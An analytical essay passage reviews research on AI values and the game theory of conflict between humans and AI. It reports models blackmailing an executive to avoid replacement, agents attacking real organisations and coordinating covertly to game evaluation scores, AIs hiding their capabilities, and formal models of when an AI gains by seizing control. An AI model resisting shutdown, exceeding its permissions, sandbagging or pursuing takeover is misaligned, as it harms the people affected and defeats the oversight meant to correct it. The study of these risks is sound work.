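A forced choice can make indifference look like a preference, since someone who doesn't care whether they get tea or coffee will still pick one if they have to. *Randomness, Not Representation* (2025) describes a rerun of the comparison between nationalities, again with GPT-4o. On a four-point scale without a middle option, the model favoured some countries' people over others. On a five-point scale that included "No preference", it gave that answer for every pair of the 11 countries. This doesn't prove that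 GPT-4o valued everyone equally, because, as Mazeika and colleagues had already noted, it might deny such preferences when asked outright, as people with prejudices do. The rerun also covered only nationality, so it doesn't show how GPT-4o would have compared humans with AIs if it could have answered "No preference".

Another weakness of the original question is that the model is asked which state of the world it would prefer, but is never told that choosing one outcome prevents the other. It might answer as if asked which of two pieces of news was more welcome. A person could prefer hearing that they had won some money to hearing that a stranger had recovered from an illness, because the win is more surprising, without being willing to let the stranger die for the money.

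The answers also depend on what the model is doing. In *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026) asked five models about 50 outcomes, either in bare questions or while the models were writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video blog script. The broad ranking of the outcomes hardly changed across these five settings, but the exchange rates between outcomes did. For the median pair, the highest rate was 2.47 times the lowest.

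In the same study, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 compared preventing AI self-modification with preventing one human death, separately for each of seven world regions. When writing a school essay, it ranked preventing self-modification higher for six of the regions. It did so for two regions when writing a video script, and for none in the other three settings. A settled view that AI interests outweigh a human life would probably not appear mainly in school essays. This is only partly reassuring, because a model that puts human life first in one setting may not do so in another.

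A ranking is more worrying if it changes what a model does. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (Zhou and Ackerman, 2026) measured how seven models ranked outcomes such as saving lives in different countries, and found the rankings consistent. It then gave the models writing tasks framed as competitions, where a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the model's entry won. If the rankings worked as motives, the models should have written better when the prize was an outcome they ranked highly. A panel of three other models, which could not see the prizes, favoured the entries with the highly ranked prize 51.2% of the time, which is indistinguishable from chance. A plain instruction to try hard had much more effect, with the panel favouring those entries 76.8% of the time.

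The prizes did affect the models' entries. When winning would fund something harmful, the panel favoured their entries over those written with no prize at stake only 40.5% of the time. But none of the prizes benefited the models themselves, so the experiment can't rule out that a model would work harder for its own benefit.

Models have some preferences that affect what they do. Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026), in *AI Revealed Preferences*, let 20 models choose between two tasks and made them carry out the one they picked. The models tended to choose shorter versions of tedious jobs, such as sorting words alphabetically. They also avoided questions whose honest answer the asker would not want to hear. This feature lowered a question's Elo rating by 310 points, which means it would lose to an otherwise equal question about 86% of the time. Wang and colleagues think that the goals of training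 do not easily explain many of these preferences. But the preferences are about work, and avoiding unwelcome truths is more like flattering people than holding them in contempt.

The Center for AI Safety's *CAIS AI Values Dashboard* applies the method of Mazeika and colleagues to newer models, including Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. It ranks people, companies and countries, but not humans against AIs. The best-known evidence that a model values itself more than humans therefore still comes from GPT-4o, which is more than two years old.

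### A taste for AI-written text

A model that never has to rank lives may still disadvantage people when it shops or hires for someone. Laurito, Davis and colleagues (2025), in *AI–AI bias*, studied this with a method from job discrimination research, where employers receive matching applications under different names. They gave a model two descriptions of the same item, one by a person and one by a language model, and asked it which item to choose. The items were 109 products, 100 scientific papers and 250 films. Five models both wrote descriptions and made the choices.

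*A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (Żatuchin, 2026) re-analyzes the data and reports that the five models chose products described by GPT-4 between 77% and 95% of the time, compared with 36% for human judges.

The human judges matter because AI systems might prefer AI-written text simply because it is better. In the study's preprint, *AI-AI Bias* (2024), the judges were research assistants who did not know which text came from a person. They mostly preferred the human product descriptions, but they chose GPT-4's summaries of scientific papers about 60% of the time. The researchers therefore concluded that the AI systems discriminated against human-written product descriptions, but left the question open for paper summaries. The human product descriptions were not careless work either, since online sellers often hire professionals to write them (Kulveit, Laurito and colleagues, *Reply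 to Yu et al*, 2025).

Yu (2025) observes in *Addressing the broader implications of AI–AI bias in decision-making systems* that nobody told the models which text was written by an AI. The models may have been responding to a style without recognising that another AI had written the text.

Żatuchin's re-analysis offers a way to test whether models are loyal to themselves. A loyal model should prefer its own writing, even allowing for differences in how attractively models write and how easily they are pleased. On products, models chose the AI-written description 78.8% of the time when they had written it themselves and 77.5% when another model had. Across products, papers and films, the advantage for a model's own text was 1.9 percentage points, which could easily be chance. The data make an advantage of more than about 4 points unlikely.

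Hiring may be different. Marginal Revolution's *Do LLMs favor outputs created by themselves?* (2025) quotes the abstract of an experiment in which models preferred résumés they had written to those written by people or other models, even when the content was equally good. The abstract reports a bias against human-written résumés of 68% to 88%. Żatuchin cites a finding that could explain both results: models rate text higher when they can easily predict it, whoever wrote it. A model's own sentences are often the easiest for it to predict, but other models' sentences may be nearly as easy.

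If that is the explanation, the bias involves none of the four motives. It could still hurt people, because someone who wrote their own application would lose to someone who paid for a chatbot. The preprint compares the cost of the chatbot to a tax on taking part in the market.

### Models that speak against humans

Some models have said that AI should rule. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o (trained it further) on 6,000 examples in which an assistant wrote code with security holes and did not tell the user about them. The examples had nothing to do with humans' place in the world, yet the fine-tuned model sometimes gave malicious advice and sometimes said that AIs should enslave humans. On a handful of questions the researchers selected, about a fifth of its answers were misaligned, while the original GPT-4o gave no such answers.

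In a control experiment, the researchers kept the insecure code but had the user request it for a computer security class. Training on these examples did not make the model hostile. Insecure code alone was therefore not enough, and what it implied about the assistant who wrote it seems to have mattered. An assistant that secretly sabotages its users is acting like a villain, and the model's training data includes many stories that show what else villains say.

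Researchers at OpenAI found support for this in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025). They identified a pattern of activity that was strong when the model processed quotations from morally dubious characters. Strengthening the pattern made the model's answers more misaligned, and weakening it made them less so. Training the model on a few hundred harmless examples restored its earlier behaviour.

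In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) found that the hostility partly depends on what is in the model before the narrow training. They could use a model's internal activity on a test question before that training to predict how misaligned its answers would be afterwards. The training also changed the model's activity in similar ways on the training examples and the unrelated test questions.

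These models' words express contempt, but imitation explains them better than real contempt does. Imitation can still do harm, because a model with control of someone's bank account can empty it whether it is playing a villain or means what it says.

In early 2026, some posts on Moltbook, an online forum for AI agents, attracted attention by denouncing humans or calling for their extinction. Moltbook resembles the discussion site Reddit, except that agents write the posts and people are supposed to just watch. According to *Let There Be Claws* (2026), Moltbook reported more than 1.5 million agent sign-ups by 2 February.

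It is hard to know who wrote the posts. *Let There Be Claws* notes that the site's checks on whether a person or an agent ran an account were weak or absent. *Frame Entrepreneurs in an AI Agent Community* (2026) reports that the busiest account posted 6,384 times in 15 days, or about once every three and a half minutes around the clock. That rate suggests automation, but the study could not confirm that every account was non-human.

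Even a genuine agent might have been repeating its owner's views. *When Agents Talk* (2026) explains that Moltbook agents run on files in which their owners set out their beliefs, personality and posting habits. An owner could quickly write an agent that called for a robot revolution. People also got around the site's checks on agents to post spam and plant hidden instructions for other agents.

Agents without such instructions could still have been playing a familiar role, since science fiction has long imagined machines talking among themselves. *The Anatomy of the Moltbook Social Graph* (2026) considers whether the activity was mostly a thin imitation of human behaviour online, and leaves open the possibility that agents socialise in ways unlike ours. The anti-human posts are therefore poor evidence of what the underlying models would do, but better evidence that people can easily produce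 hostile agents, which is also dangerous.

### Blackmail in a fictional company

Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment* (2025) tested how 16 models from several companies behaved when given control of email accounts at fictional firms. In the best-known scenario, the model reads that an executive is about to shut it down and replace it, and that he is having an affair. Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash each blackmailed him in 96% of runs. The researchers deliberately left the models few other ways to prevent the replacement, so the figure doesn't predict how often models would do this in an ordinary office.

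*Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026) reprints part of a text in which Anthropic states that models from every major provider tested showed at least some willingness to do harm of this kind. In extreme scenarios, according to Anthropic, they took actions that could lead to someone's death. Anthropic knew of no such case in real use at the time.

The researchers also varied the model's reasons for acting against the company. A threat of replacement could lead to blackmail even when the company's plans didn't conflict with the model's assigned goal. A conflict of goals could lead a model to leak company secrets even when it faced no threat of replacement. When the researchers removed both, no model blackmailed anyone. That pattern fits self-protection, including protection of a goal, as we would expect from the instrumental convergence thesis. It doesn't fit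 contempt for humans, which would remain without the threat or the conflict.

The models may still have been imitating fiction, since an affair, a secret and a deadline make a familiar plot. One result counts against the idea that they were only playing along with a story. When a version of the test asked Claude Opus 4 to consider whether the situation was real, it blackmailed the executive in 55.1% of the runs in which it wrote that the situation was real, and in 6.5% of those in which it wrote that it was a test. A model that was only playing a role should be more willing to blackmail when it believes the situation is a test. But a model could have learnt from stories how a threatened machine behaves, and then do the same when it takes the threat to be real. It may also have learnt to behave well when it thinks it is being graded.

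### Attacks on real targets

By the summer of 2026, AI agents had attacked real organisations. All the known cases below began in tests of hacking ability, where the agent's whole task is to break into something.

The simplest excuse for such an agent is that it thought the target wasn't real. This may apply to four incidents Anthropic examined, in which testers had told Claude it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected it to the open internet. The models also ran without the cyber safeguards Anthropic includes in released versions. Anthropic then had Claude review 9.2 million transcripts that an earlier scan had flagged, and found no other case as severe.

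In a separate case, on 28 July 2026, security staff at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, noticed unusual data transfers out of its research systems. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, agents in a hacking test had taken sustained, unsanctioned action against real people and organisations. The institute had given the agents access to the open internet and disabled some safety filters.

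Constellation Research quotes the institute's figures in *UK's AISI finds 19 instances where Anthropic's Mythos, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol tried attacks*. The institute ran the test 122 times, and agents took unsanctioned action against real targets in 10 of those runs, or about 8%. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions counted. In one case it submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer. The institute knew of no resulting harm.

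Indifference fits this better than the other motives. The maintainer had not threatened the model, and nothing in the institute's findings suggests that the model looked down on him. Habit is another possibility, because a model that has practised on many artificial targets may treat a real one the same way.

OpenAI's agents caused the largest of these incidents. During a hacking evaluation in July 2026, they spent several days breaking into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI then let three outside investigators work at its offices for a total of six days. Two came from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, and one from Redwood Research, which studies AI safety.

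METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents had communicated on an unsanctioned message board, although OpenAI had meant to keep them isolated. About 700 of them joined the attack. According to noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident*, the investigators had more than 70,000 messages and files from the board, and about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' reasoning. OpenAI could remove confidential information from the report, but METR stated that nothing removed was important to its conclusions, except where the report noted it.

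As far as METR could tell, the hundreds of agents that organised the attack without their makers' knowledge did so mainly to learn how the evaluation scored them. They were trying to use other people's computers to get higher scores, and were not hostile to Hugging Face or to humanity. So although the attack resembles the uprising in Capek's play, the agents were closer to the indifferent mind described in the previous section, except that their goal was a test score and they did not need to remove anyone to pursue it.

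The agents' cooperation doesn't show that they valued one another above humans either. An agent could benefit from the board however little it valued the others, just as students may share stolen exam papers without much affection for each other. But the cooperation made the attack worse for the people at Hugging Face, whatever the agents' motives.

The investigation does not explain where this behaviour came from. Redwood Research reports that almost all the data came from 7 to 13 July, and that the model GPT-5.6 Sol accounted for only about 5% of the activity. OpenAI has said that agents had been using unsanctioned message boards in training since May, but the investigation did not cover that period.

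## Why might humans and AI fight when both would lose by it?

Companies can still switch off AI agents like the ones that attacked Hugging Face, while a superintelligence might defeat humanity with almost no harm to itself. An AI system roughly as powerful as humanity might win or lose a fight with humans, and either way the fight would destroy much of what both sides wanted. Both would do better in peace, but they might still fight for several reasons.

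### A game in which both sides attack

In *AI Rights for Human Safety*, Salib and Goldstein (2026) model a contest between humans and artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI able to do most of the work humans can do. They assume that the AGI is at least partly misaligned. Each side can attack or hold back. An attack is anything that stops the other side from pursuing its goals, so humans attack the AI if they shut it down or retrain it. The table gives the payoffs, with the humans' first.

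| | AI attacks | AI holds back |
|---|---|---|
| **Humans attack** | 1,000; 1,000 | 5,000; 0 |
| **Humans hold back** | 0; 5,000 | 3,000; 3,000 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma, like the one Ana and Ben faced at their well. Humans do better by attacking whether the AI holds back (5,000 rather than 3,000) or attacks (1,000 rather than nothing), and the same is true for the AI. So both attack and get 1,000 each, although peace would have given each 3,000. Their combined total of 2,000 is the lowest of any outcome, but a side that holds back while the other attacks gets nothing.

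Salib and Goldstein stress that only how the numbers compare matters, not their exact values. They assume that an attacker can gain, because the winner gets resources the loser would have used. They also assume that attacks destroy resources, that two attacks destroy more than one, and that attacking is better than having to defend. Attacks in this game are all-out. A side that only wounded its opponent would have to expect a counterattack, so each side has a reason to make the damage permanent.

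The law gives humans a reason to attack in the first place. An AI system is its maker's property, and the maker may delete it. A system whose goals overlap with its owner's by 40% is worth much less to the owner than a replacement whose goals overlap by 80%, so the company will want to make the switch. The AI has a reason to resist, and if it does, the police and the government will take the company's side. Threatening the AI with punishment would not help much, since it already expects deletion. (Salib and Goldstein's own solution is to give AIs contract and property rights, so that they have something to lose.)

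### When peace is also an equilibrium

Suppose we change one number in the table, so that a side that attacks while the other holds back gets 2,000 instead of 5,000, perhaps because the fighting ruins most of what it wanted to take. Holding back is now the better reply to a peaceful opponent, so each side does best to match the other's move, as Ana and Ben did under the village's fine. Game theorists call this an assurance game, and peace and mutual attack are both equilibria in it.

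Each side's choice then depends on *q*, the probability it assigns to the other side attacking. Attacking is worth 1,000*q* + 2,000(1 − *q*) on average, and holding back is worth 3,000(1 − *q*). The two are equal when *q* is one half, so a side should hold back if it thinks the other will probably do the same.

Which of the two games applies therefore depends on whether a side gains more by attacking a peaceful opponent than by keeping the peace. Attacking is more attractive when victory is likely and there is much to win, and less attractive when war would be destructive or peace brings large benefits. Salib and Goldstein accept that relations between humans and AI could be an assurance game. They also mention chicken, in which an attack by both sides is so bad that each would rather give way than fight back. They chose the prisoner's dilemma because it fits many conflicts and is the hardest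 of these games to escape.

An assurance game still requires each side to have reason to trust the other. *The Possibility of Artificial Intelligence Becoming a Subject and the Alignment Problem* (2026) discusses this game as a model for humans and AGI, and finds that present AI development doesn't meet the conditions for cooperation. Even developers can't see what their systems value, and the systems have no reason to believe that humans are looking after their welfare and no recourse if humans break their word.

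Saklakov (2026), in *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question*, calculates when an attack would pay better than peace for the AI. In this model the AI earns a reward of 1 in every time step that it runs, and in each step humans shut it down with probability *p*. The AI values a reward one step later at only *γ* times its present worth, so a higher *γ* means a more patient AI. If it never fights, it can expect

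1 + *γ*(1 − *p*) + *γ*²(1 − *p*)² + … = 1 / (1 − *γ*(1 − *p*)).

If the AI seizes control at once, it loses an amount *C* and misses the first step's reward, but nobody can ever shut it down. Seizing control is then worth *γ* / (1 − *γ*) − *C*.

An AI with *γ* = 0.99 that faces a 1% risk of shutdown per step values cooperation at 50.25 and fighting at 99 − *C*, where *C* is the reward it gives up to take over. It fights if *C* is less than 48.75 steps of reward. With *γ* = 0.9 and a 10% risk, it would give up only about 3.7 steps. With *γ* = 0.5 and a 50% risk, it would not fight even if *C* were zero, because it cares so little about the future.

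Saklakov then lets humans respond. If the AI would lose by attacking humans who trust it, trust and cooperation form an equilibrium, though humans who wrongly suspect the AI may still strike first. If it would lose nothing by attacking, humans who know this have a reason to shut it down, and no peaceful equilibrium exists.

In the model, a takeover always succeeds, which makes fighting look better than it is. If a failed attempt instead ends in shutdown, then even if trying has no other downside, the patient AI facing a 1% risk should attack only if its chance of success is above 51%, since 50.25 is about 51% of 99.

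But the risk of shutdown can change too. If frightened humans raise it to 10% per step, cooperation is worth only 9.2 to the AI, and a takeover with a one-in-ten chance of success becomes worth attempting. At a risk of 0.1%, the AI would need about a 92% chance of success. Humans who are nervous and ready to shut the AI down can therefore make an attack more likely, unless the switch is so hard to disable that an attack would almost certainly fail.

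### Fear of each other's fear

In *Leviathan* (1651), the philosopher Thomas Hobbes thought that people without a government would fight for gain, reputation and safety. Someone who wants nothing that belongs to his neighbours may still attack them for safety, because he can't be sure they want nothing of his, and striking first may be his best protection. Hobbes assumed that people are roughly equal in strength, because even the weakest can kill the strongest by stealth or with allies. His argument therefore fits an AI of roughly human power better than a superintelligence, which would have little to fear from us. Salib and Goldstein call the present legal position of humans and AI a "state of nature", the traditional name for life without government. Governments do exist, but as between humans and AI, their laws protect only humans.

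The economist Thomas Schelling (1958) examined in *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack* how a small fear of attack could grow as each side considered what the other was afraid of. In his best-known example, a householder with a gun meets an armed burglar at night. Both would be happy for the burglar to leave quietly. But the burglar may shoot because he thinks the householder is about to shoot, and the householder may shoot because he can guess what the burglar is thinking.

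The assurance game can show how such fear adds up. Suppose that attacking a peaceful opponent is now worth 2,900, only slightly less than the 3,000 from peace. Holding back is then better only if the chance of being attacked is below one in eleven, or about 9%. Humans think there is a 5% chance that the AI is hostile and will attack whatever they do. That risk alone isn't enough to make them attack, but they also think that a peaceful AI has a 5% chance of being frightened enough to attack. The total risk is 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.05, or 9.75%, so they attack. If the AI can work this out, it will expect the attack and try to strike first, even if it was neither hostile nor frightened to begin with.

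If each 5% were 2%, the total would be about 4% and humans would hold back, so a little fear does not always end in war. Making a surprise attack less useful also helps prevent war. During the Cold War, the superpowers hid missiles in silos and submarines so they could still retaliate after a first strike, which gave both less reason to launch one. Similarly, an AI with safe backup copies might have less reason to panic about a shutdown. But those copies would also make it harder for humans to stop an AI that really was hostile.

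### Why not make a deal?

In these games the two sides can't negotiate. The political scientist James Fearon asked why they wouldn't simply agree on what a war would probably give them and avoid the losses from fighting. In *Rationalist explanations for war* (1995), he showed that under very broad conditions there are settlements both sides would prefer to war. In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, Goldstein applies this bargaining model to humans and AGI.

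Suppose the two sides dispute resources worth 1 in total. A war would destroy a share *d* of them, and the winner would take the rest. A side with a probability *p* of winning can expect *p*(1 − *d*) from war. If the odds are even and war destroys 20%, each side expects 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4. Any split that gives each side more than 0.4 is better for both than fighting.

A stronger side can demand better terms, but a deal is still possible. If war would destroy 0.2 of the total at stake and the AI had a 90% chance of winning, the AI would expect 0.72 from war and humans would expect 0.08. Both would therefore prefer any split that gave the AI between 0.72 and 0.92. This range is 0.2 wide whatever each side's odds of winning, because it equals the share that war would destroy.

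An imbalance of power therefore doesn't explain why rational sides would fight. Goldstein considers two other explanations, disagreements about who would win and promises that nobody can rely on, and argues that both problems would be unusually bad between humans and AI.

### Disagreement about who would win

Suppose two sides are dividing something worth 1, and a war would leave the winner with 0.8 and the loser with nothing. If each side thinks it has a 70% chance of winning, each expects 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.56 from war and won't settle for less. Their demands add up to 1.12, which is more than there is to share. If each put its chances at 60%, the demands would add up to 0.96 and a deal would still be possible.

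The less a war would destroy, the less overconfidence it takes to cause one. If a war destroyed only 5% of the resources, no deal would satisfy both sides if each believed it had a 53% chance of winning. A war fought mainly by hacking might destroy very little, so it could be easier to start.

Goldstein gives many reasons why the odds would be hard to judge. Nobody has ever fought such a war, so there are no past results to consult. Nerve gas doesn't work on software, AI systems can behave unexpectedly outside their training conditions, and multiple-choice test scores don't show how a model would do in battle. But two sides can be equally unsure and still agree about the odds, so a disagreement must have some other cause. Goldstein suggests that AI may draw different conclusions from the same evidence, and that many humans may refuse to believe that a machine could beat them. Humans who were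 certain of victory would demand a 0.8 share, and the AI would accept the remaining 0.2 only if it thought its own chance of winning was 25% or less.

Each side could try to avoid a fight by showing the other how strong it is, but either may gain by bluffing, and a side sometimes loses an advantage by revealing it. For example, if an AI's best weapon is a security hole that nobody else has noticed, humans will fix the hole as soon as the AI shows it to them.

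An AI may also have a reason to seem weak. *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* (Mohseni, 2026) considers humans who would halt any AI they knew to be highly capable. If such AIs are not too common, and they lose less by hiding their abilities than they expect to gain by continuing to run, they will all hide them. This includes AIs whose goals match ours, as long as they value continuing. Humans could then learn little about an AI's abilities from a weak test result, and little about its goals from catching it hiding them. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) notes that bargaining failures of this kind come from the parties' incentives rather than from a lack of ability, so general progress in AI may not prevent them.

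### A promise the stronger side won't keep

Two sides that agree about the odds may still fight if one can't trust the other to keep a deal. This is called a commitment problem, and it gets worse when the balance of power is changing. Goldstein describes a simple version with two rounds of bargaining. As an illustration, suppose the disputed resources are worth 1 in each round. Humans have an 80% chance of winning a war in the first round, but only a 20% chance in the second, because the AI has grown stronger. War destroys 20% of the resources for good, and whoever wins in the first round keeps what is left in both rounds.

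If humans fight immediately, they can expect 0.8 × (0.8 + 0.8) = 1.28. If they make peace, the most the AI can give them in the first round is everything, worth 1.00. In the second round, a war would be worth only 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16 to them, so the AI has no reason to offer more. Peace is therefore worth at most 1.16 to humans, and they do better to attack while they are still strong.

The AI wants to prevent an early war, since it can expect only 0.32 from one. Suppose it offers humans everything in the first round and 0.3 in the second. Humans would get 1.30 and the AI 0.7, which is better for both than fighting. But in the second round, the AI can cut its offer to 0.16, because humans will be too weak by then to get more by fighting. Humans can foresee this, so they can't rely on the offer unless something binds the AI to it. They would attack even if they expected to share the second round's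 gains from peace equally, because they would get only 0.26 in that round and 1.26 in total.

A smaller change in power would give humans less reason to fight. If their chance of winning fell only to 40%, they could count on 0.32 in the second round, and peace could be worth up to 1.32 to them. Goldstein expects the change to be large and possibly sudden, because developers keep adding data and computing power, new abilities sometimes appear abruptly, and AI increasingly helps to improve AI. A sudden change also leaves the declining side less time to find allies or reach an agreement.

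Wars that a declining power starts for this reason are called preventive wars. Thucydides blamed the war between Athens and Sparta on Sparta's fear of Athens' growing power, and in 1981 Israel bombed a nuclear reactor in Iraq to stop that country from developing nuclear weapons. Humans might not need a war. In Mohseni's version of the problem, they halt the AI's development while they still can, although this may leave both sides worse off than a deal would. If the AI could commit to later terms, humans would halt it only when no deal would be better than halting. But whatever enforced the commitment would have to bind an AI that might later be smart enough to get around it. Mohseni therefore recommends building this enforcement while humans can still halt the AI, because later the AI will be able to demand better terms.

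Some deals would themselves change the balance of power. An AI that accepts an off switch becomes weaker in every later dispute, and so do humans who allow an AI to improve itself. Goldstein sees no obvious compromise on self-improvement, because allowing even a little of it shifts power slightly. Countries have had the same difficulty with high ground on a border, since whoever gets it in a settlement is better placed to win the next war.

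### Where would the fighting stop?

Once a war starts, it can grow larger than either side wants. Goldstein describes the choice between limited and total war as another assurance game. Each side gets 0.4 if both limit the war and 0.1 if neither does. A side that fights a total war against a restrained enemy gets 0.3, and the enemy gets nothing. So limiting the war makes sense for each side only if it thinks the other will probably do the same.

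Human enemies sometimes limit a war without discussing it, because some stopping places are obvious to everyone. Schelling called these focal points. If several people can win a prize by picking the same positive number without conferring, they tend to pick 1. In a war, rivers, coastlines and borders can serve as focal points, and so can the difference between nuclear and conventional weapons. In the Korean War, for example, China and the United States fought each other in Korea without trying to conquer each other's territory.

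Goldstein thinks that many of these stopping places would be missing in a war with AI. A human army can spare the enemy's cities, hoping the enemy will do the same. An AI may have no cities, civilians or territory to spare, and its computers may be in the middle of human cities. A ban on biological weapons would protect only humans. Without comparable things to threaten or protect, the two sides could not easily reciprocate restraint, and Goldstein fears that the war would become total.

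This may be too gloomy about AI systems that learn from human writing. Such a system would know about the Geneva Conventions and would probably pick 1 in the number game. That knowledge wouldn't give it a reason to stop, but its need for data centres and chip factories might. A rule that protected these along with hospitals and farms could benefit both sides.

Goldstein suggests something similar, borrowing a 1955 idea from the physicist Leo Szilard. Humans could publish a "price list" that matched each of their cities with a particular group of computers, so that the AI would know what it would lose by attacking. He also proposes keeping military AIs clearly separate from civilian ones, and perhaps giving AI a territory of its own, such as Antarctica.

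### Could humans and AI avoid a war?

Most disputes end in compromise, as Goldstein himself points out. Countries constantly argue about fish, tariffs and borders, but very few of these arguments lead to war. *Some economics of artificial superintelligence* (2025) is optimistic even about a selfish superintelligence stronger than humanity. It argues that power and misalignment aren't enough for doom, partly because an AI can't steal what people haven't produced yet. A bandit who plans to come back next year has a reason to leave the farmer his seed corn. But humanity does badly, according to the paper, if several conditions hold at once, including that humans can't credibly punish the AI.

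The long record of compromise is encouraging, but it comes from disputes between humans, who knew a lot about each other and whose relative power usually changed slowly. Goldstein argues that both advantages may be missing with AI. But the causes of war he describes don't make war certain. *War Is in the Error Term*, an article on wars between states, argues that Fearon's conditions are necessary for war but not sufficient. On this view, explaining why a particular crisis led to war is like explaining why a coin came up heads. Goldstein thinks there is a significant chance of war between humans and AI, but he doesn't put a number on it.

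Goldstein's remedies follow from the causes he identifies. War games, better tests of military ability, and research into how AI systems work internally could help both sides agree about their odds of winning. Limits on the growth of AI capabilities, especially on AI that improves AI, would make shifts in power smaller. More trade would make peace more valuable. Goldstein would also let AIs take part in democratic politics, as citizens of existing countries or in a democratic state of their own, because democracies almost never go to war with each other. But that record comes from democracies with human voters, and it may not hold for voters who can copy themselves.

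Some of these remedies could interfere with others. If better tests showed humans that an AI was about to overtake them, the two sides would no longer disagree about the odds, but humans would have a reason to attack immediately, as in the two-round example, where nobody is mistaken about anything. A territory would give AI something to lose, but also a place to build up its strength. Limiting capabilities looks like the most useful remedy, because an AI that changes slowly is easier to measure and less likely to become powerful enough to gain by breaking its promises. But somebody would have to enforce the limit on companies and governments that could benefit from breaking it.

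### Would there be two sides?

All these calculations treat "humans" and "AIs" as single players. Salib and Goldstein think this could be realistic for AIs. If many copies of one system had the same goals and could coordinate, they would in effect make decisions as one, and the first AGI might attract so much investment that nobody built a second. Hundreds of OpenAI's agents did organise an attack together, but they shared the narrow aim of learning how a test scored them, and a war would take much more cooperation.

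Goldstein describes how AIs might gradually form a government. They could begin by going on strike against the companies that use them, then pool money for research, and later set up police forces and taxes. Even without a government, loosely organised AIs could wage a guerrilla war, especially in a country with weak institutions. He suggests building AIs with very different designs to make it harder for them to cooperate. He borrows an example from Schelling, in which a man with six bullets can hold off a mob of twenty if its members fail to coordinate.

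Divisions among humans may also lead to conflict. A company that shuts down a misaligned AI keeps the benefit, but the AI might retaliate against anyone it expects to take the company's side. The company may therefore attack when humanity as a whole would do better to hold back. Saklakov adds that rival groups of humans might compete for an AI's loyalty. One group might then offer an AI a reason to fight another, even if the AI had no reason to fight humanity as a whole. Humans could also lose bargaining power if they are divided. Mohseni shows that if an AI can get what it needs from any of several identical groups, they will undercut one another until each receives no more than it would have had without a deal.

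Countries may fear each other's AI more than AI itself. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that a race could leave governments unsure about the balance of power and afraid that rivals will overtake them. It also warns that humanity could lose control of AI altogether. The declining side in the two-round example could also be a country whose rival has better AI.

*Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) studies how such a rival might prevent a war by convincing the other country that it would not abuse a decisive advantage. A promise alone is weak evidence, because a country that planned to abuse its advantage would make the same promise.

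A war over AI might therefore have humans and AIs on both sides. Goldstein would like AIs to identify with their countries, so that they are less likely to unite against humans. That might work, but a country with millions of loyal AIs would frighten its neighbours.

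## Can trade and legal rights keep the peace as AI needs humans less?

Goldstein proposed more trade as one remedy against war between humans and AI. Today an AI can't trade on its own account because it owns nothing, courts won't enforce promises made to it, and its owner may take whatever it earns. Salib and Goldstein would give AGIs the legal right to make contracts, own property and sue anyone who wrongfully harms them, as companies already can. The proposal aims to protect humans, so it doesn't depend on whether an AI feels anything.

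### Why a promise not to shut it down may fail

A simpler plan would forbid people to delete a misaligned AI or change its goals. This would address one reason for the AI to attack, its fear of deletion, but humans could still make it work for them all day. The table shows the payoffs that Salib and Goldstein assign in this case, with the humans' payoffs first.

| | AI attacks | AI obeys |
|---|---|---|
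| **Humans exploit the AI** | 1,000; 1,000 | 3,500; 1,500 |
| **Humans leave it alone** | 0; 5,000 | 3,000; 3,000 |

Humans do better by exploiting the AI, whatever the AI does. An AI that expects this gets 1,500 by obeying and 1,000 by attacking, so it obeys. In the original game, humans who attacked a peaceful AI got 5,000 and the AI got nothing, so the law in effect moves 1,500 from humans to the AI.

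Oddly, this peace would end if humans became kinder and left the AI alone, because the AI would then get 3,000 by obeying and 5,000 by attacking. The peace is also fragile. Suppose the losses from fighting were larger, so that beating a peaceful opponent was worth only 3,999. The AI must get more than 1,000 or it will rebel. Humans must keep more than 3,000 or they will prefer to leave the AI alone, and then it will attack. Together they need more than 4,000, but only 3,999 is available, so no version of the right can keep the peace.

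Even where the payoffs favor peace, the AI has reason to doubt that humans will keep their promise. Humans lose whatever the right gives the AI, so they will be tempted to break the promise, especially if the AI is growing stronger. An AI that expects them to break it is back in the prisoner's dilemma.

### Many small bargains

A trade can make both sides better off. In Salib and Goldstein's example, a buyer and a seller each get a payoff of 1 without a sale and 3 with one. If there are no courts, a buyer who takes the goods without paying gets 5 and the seller gets nothing. The seller can cheat in the same way, so this is another prisoner's dilemma and nobody trades. If a court makes cheats pay compensation, cheating an honest partner brings only 2, so both sides do better by keeping the bargain.

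Humans and an AI could not rely on a contract not to destroy each other, because a breach might leave no court to enforce it, or nobody to sue. But a court could enforce smaller bargains. For example, an AI might design a vaccine in return for computing time to use for any goal of its own, and the two sides could make another deal the next month.

Contracts would be of little use to an AI without the rights to own property and to sue. Anyone could take its earnings if it could not own property, and people could force it to accept their terms by threatening to damage it if it could not sue. Salib and Goldstein cite the Portuguese Inquisition, which made its victims surrender all their assets. Foreigners became reluctant to do business with Portuguese merchants because they could not recover a loan once the borrower was in prison.

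### When is trade worth more than an attack?

Suppose trade adds an amount *t* to the 3,000 that each side got from peace in the original game.

| | AI attacks | AI trades |
|---|---|---|
| **Humans attack** | 1,000; 1,000 | 5,000; 0 |
| **Humans trade** | 0; 5,000 | 3,000 + *t*; 3,000 + *t* |

If *t* is more than 2,000, a side that expects the other to trade does better by trading too. But a side that expects an attack still gets 1,000 by attacking and nothing by trading. Trade has therefore turned the prisoner's dilemma into an assurance game, in which mutual attack is still an equilibrium.

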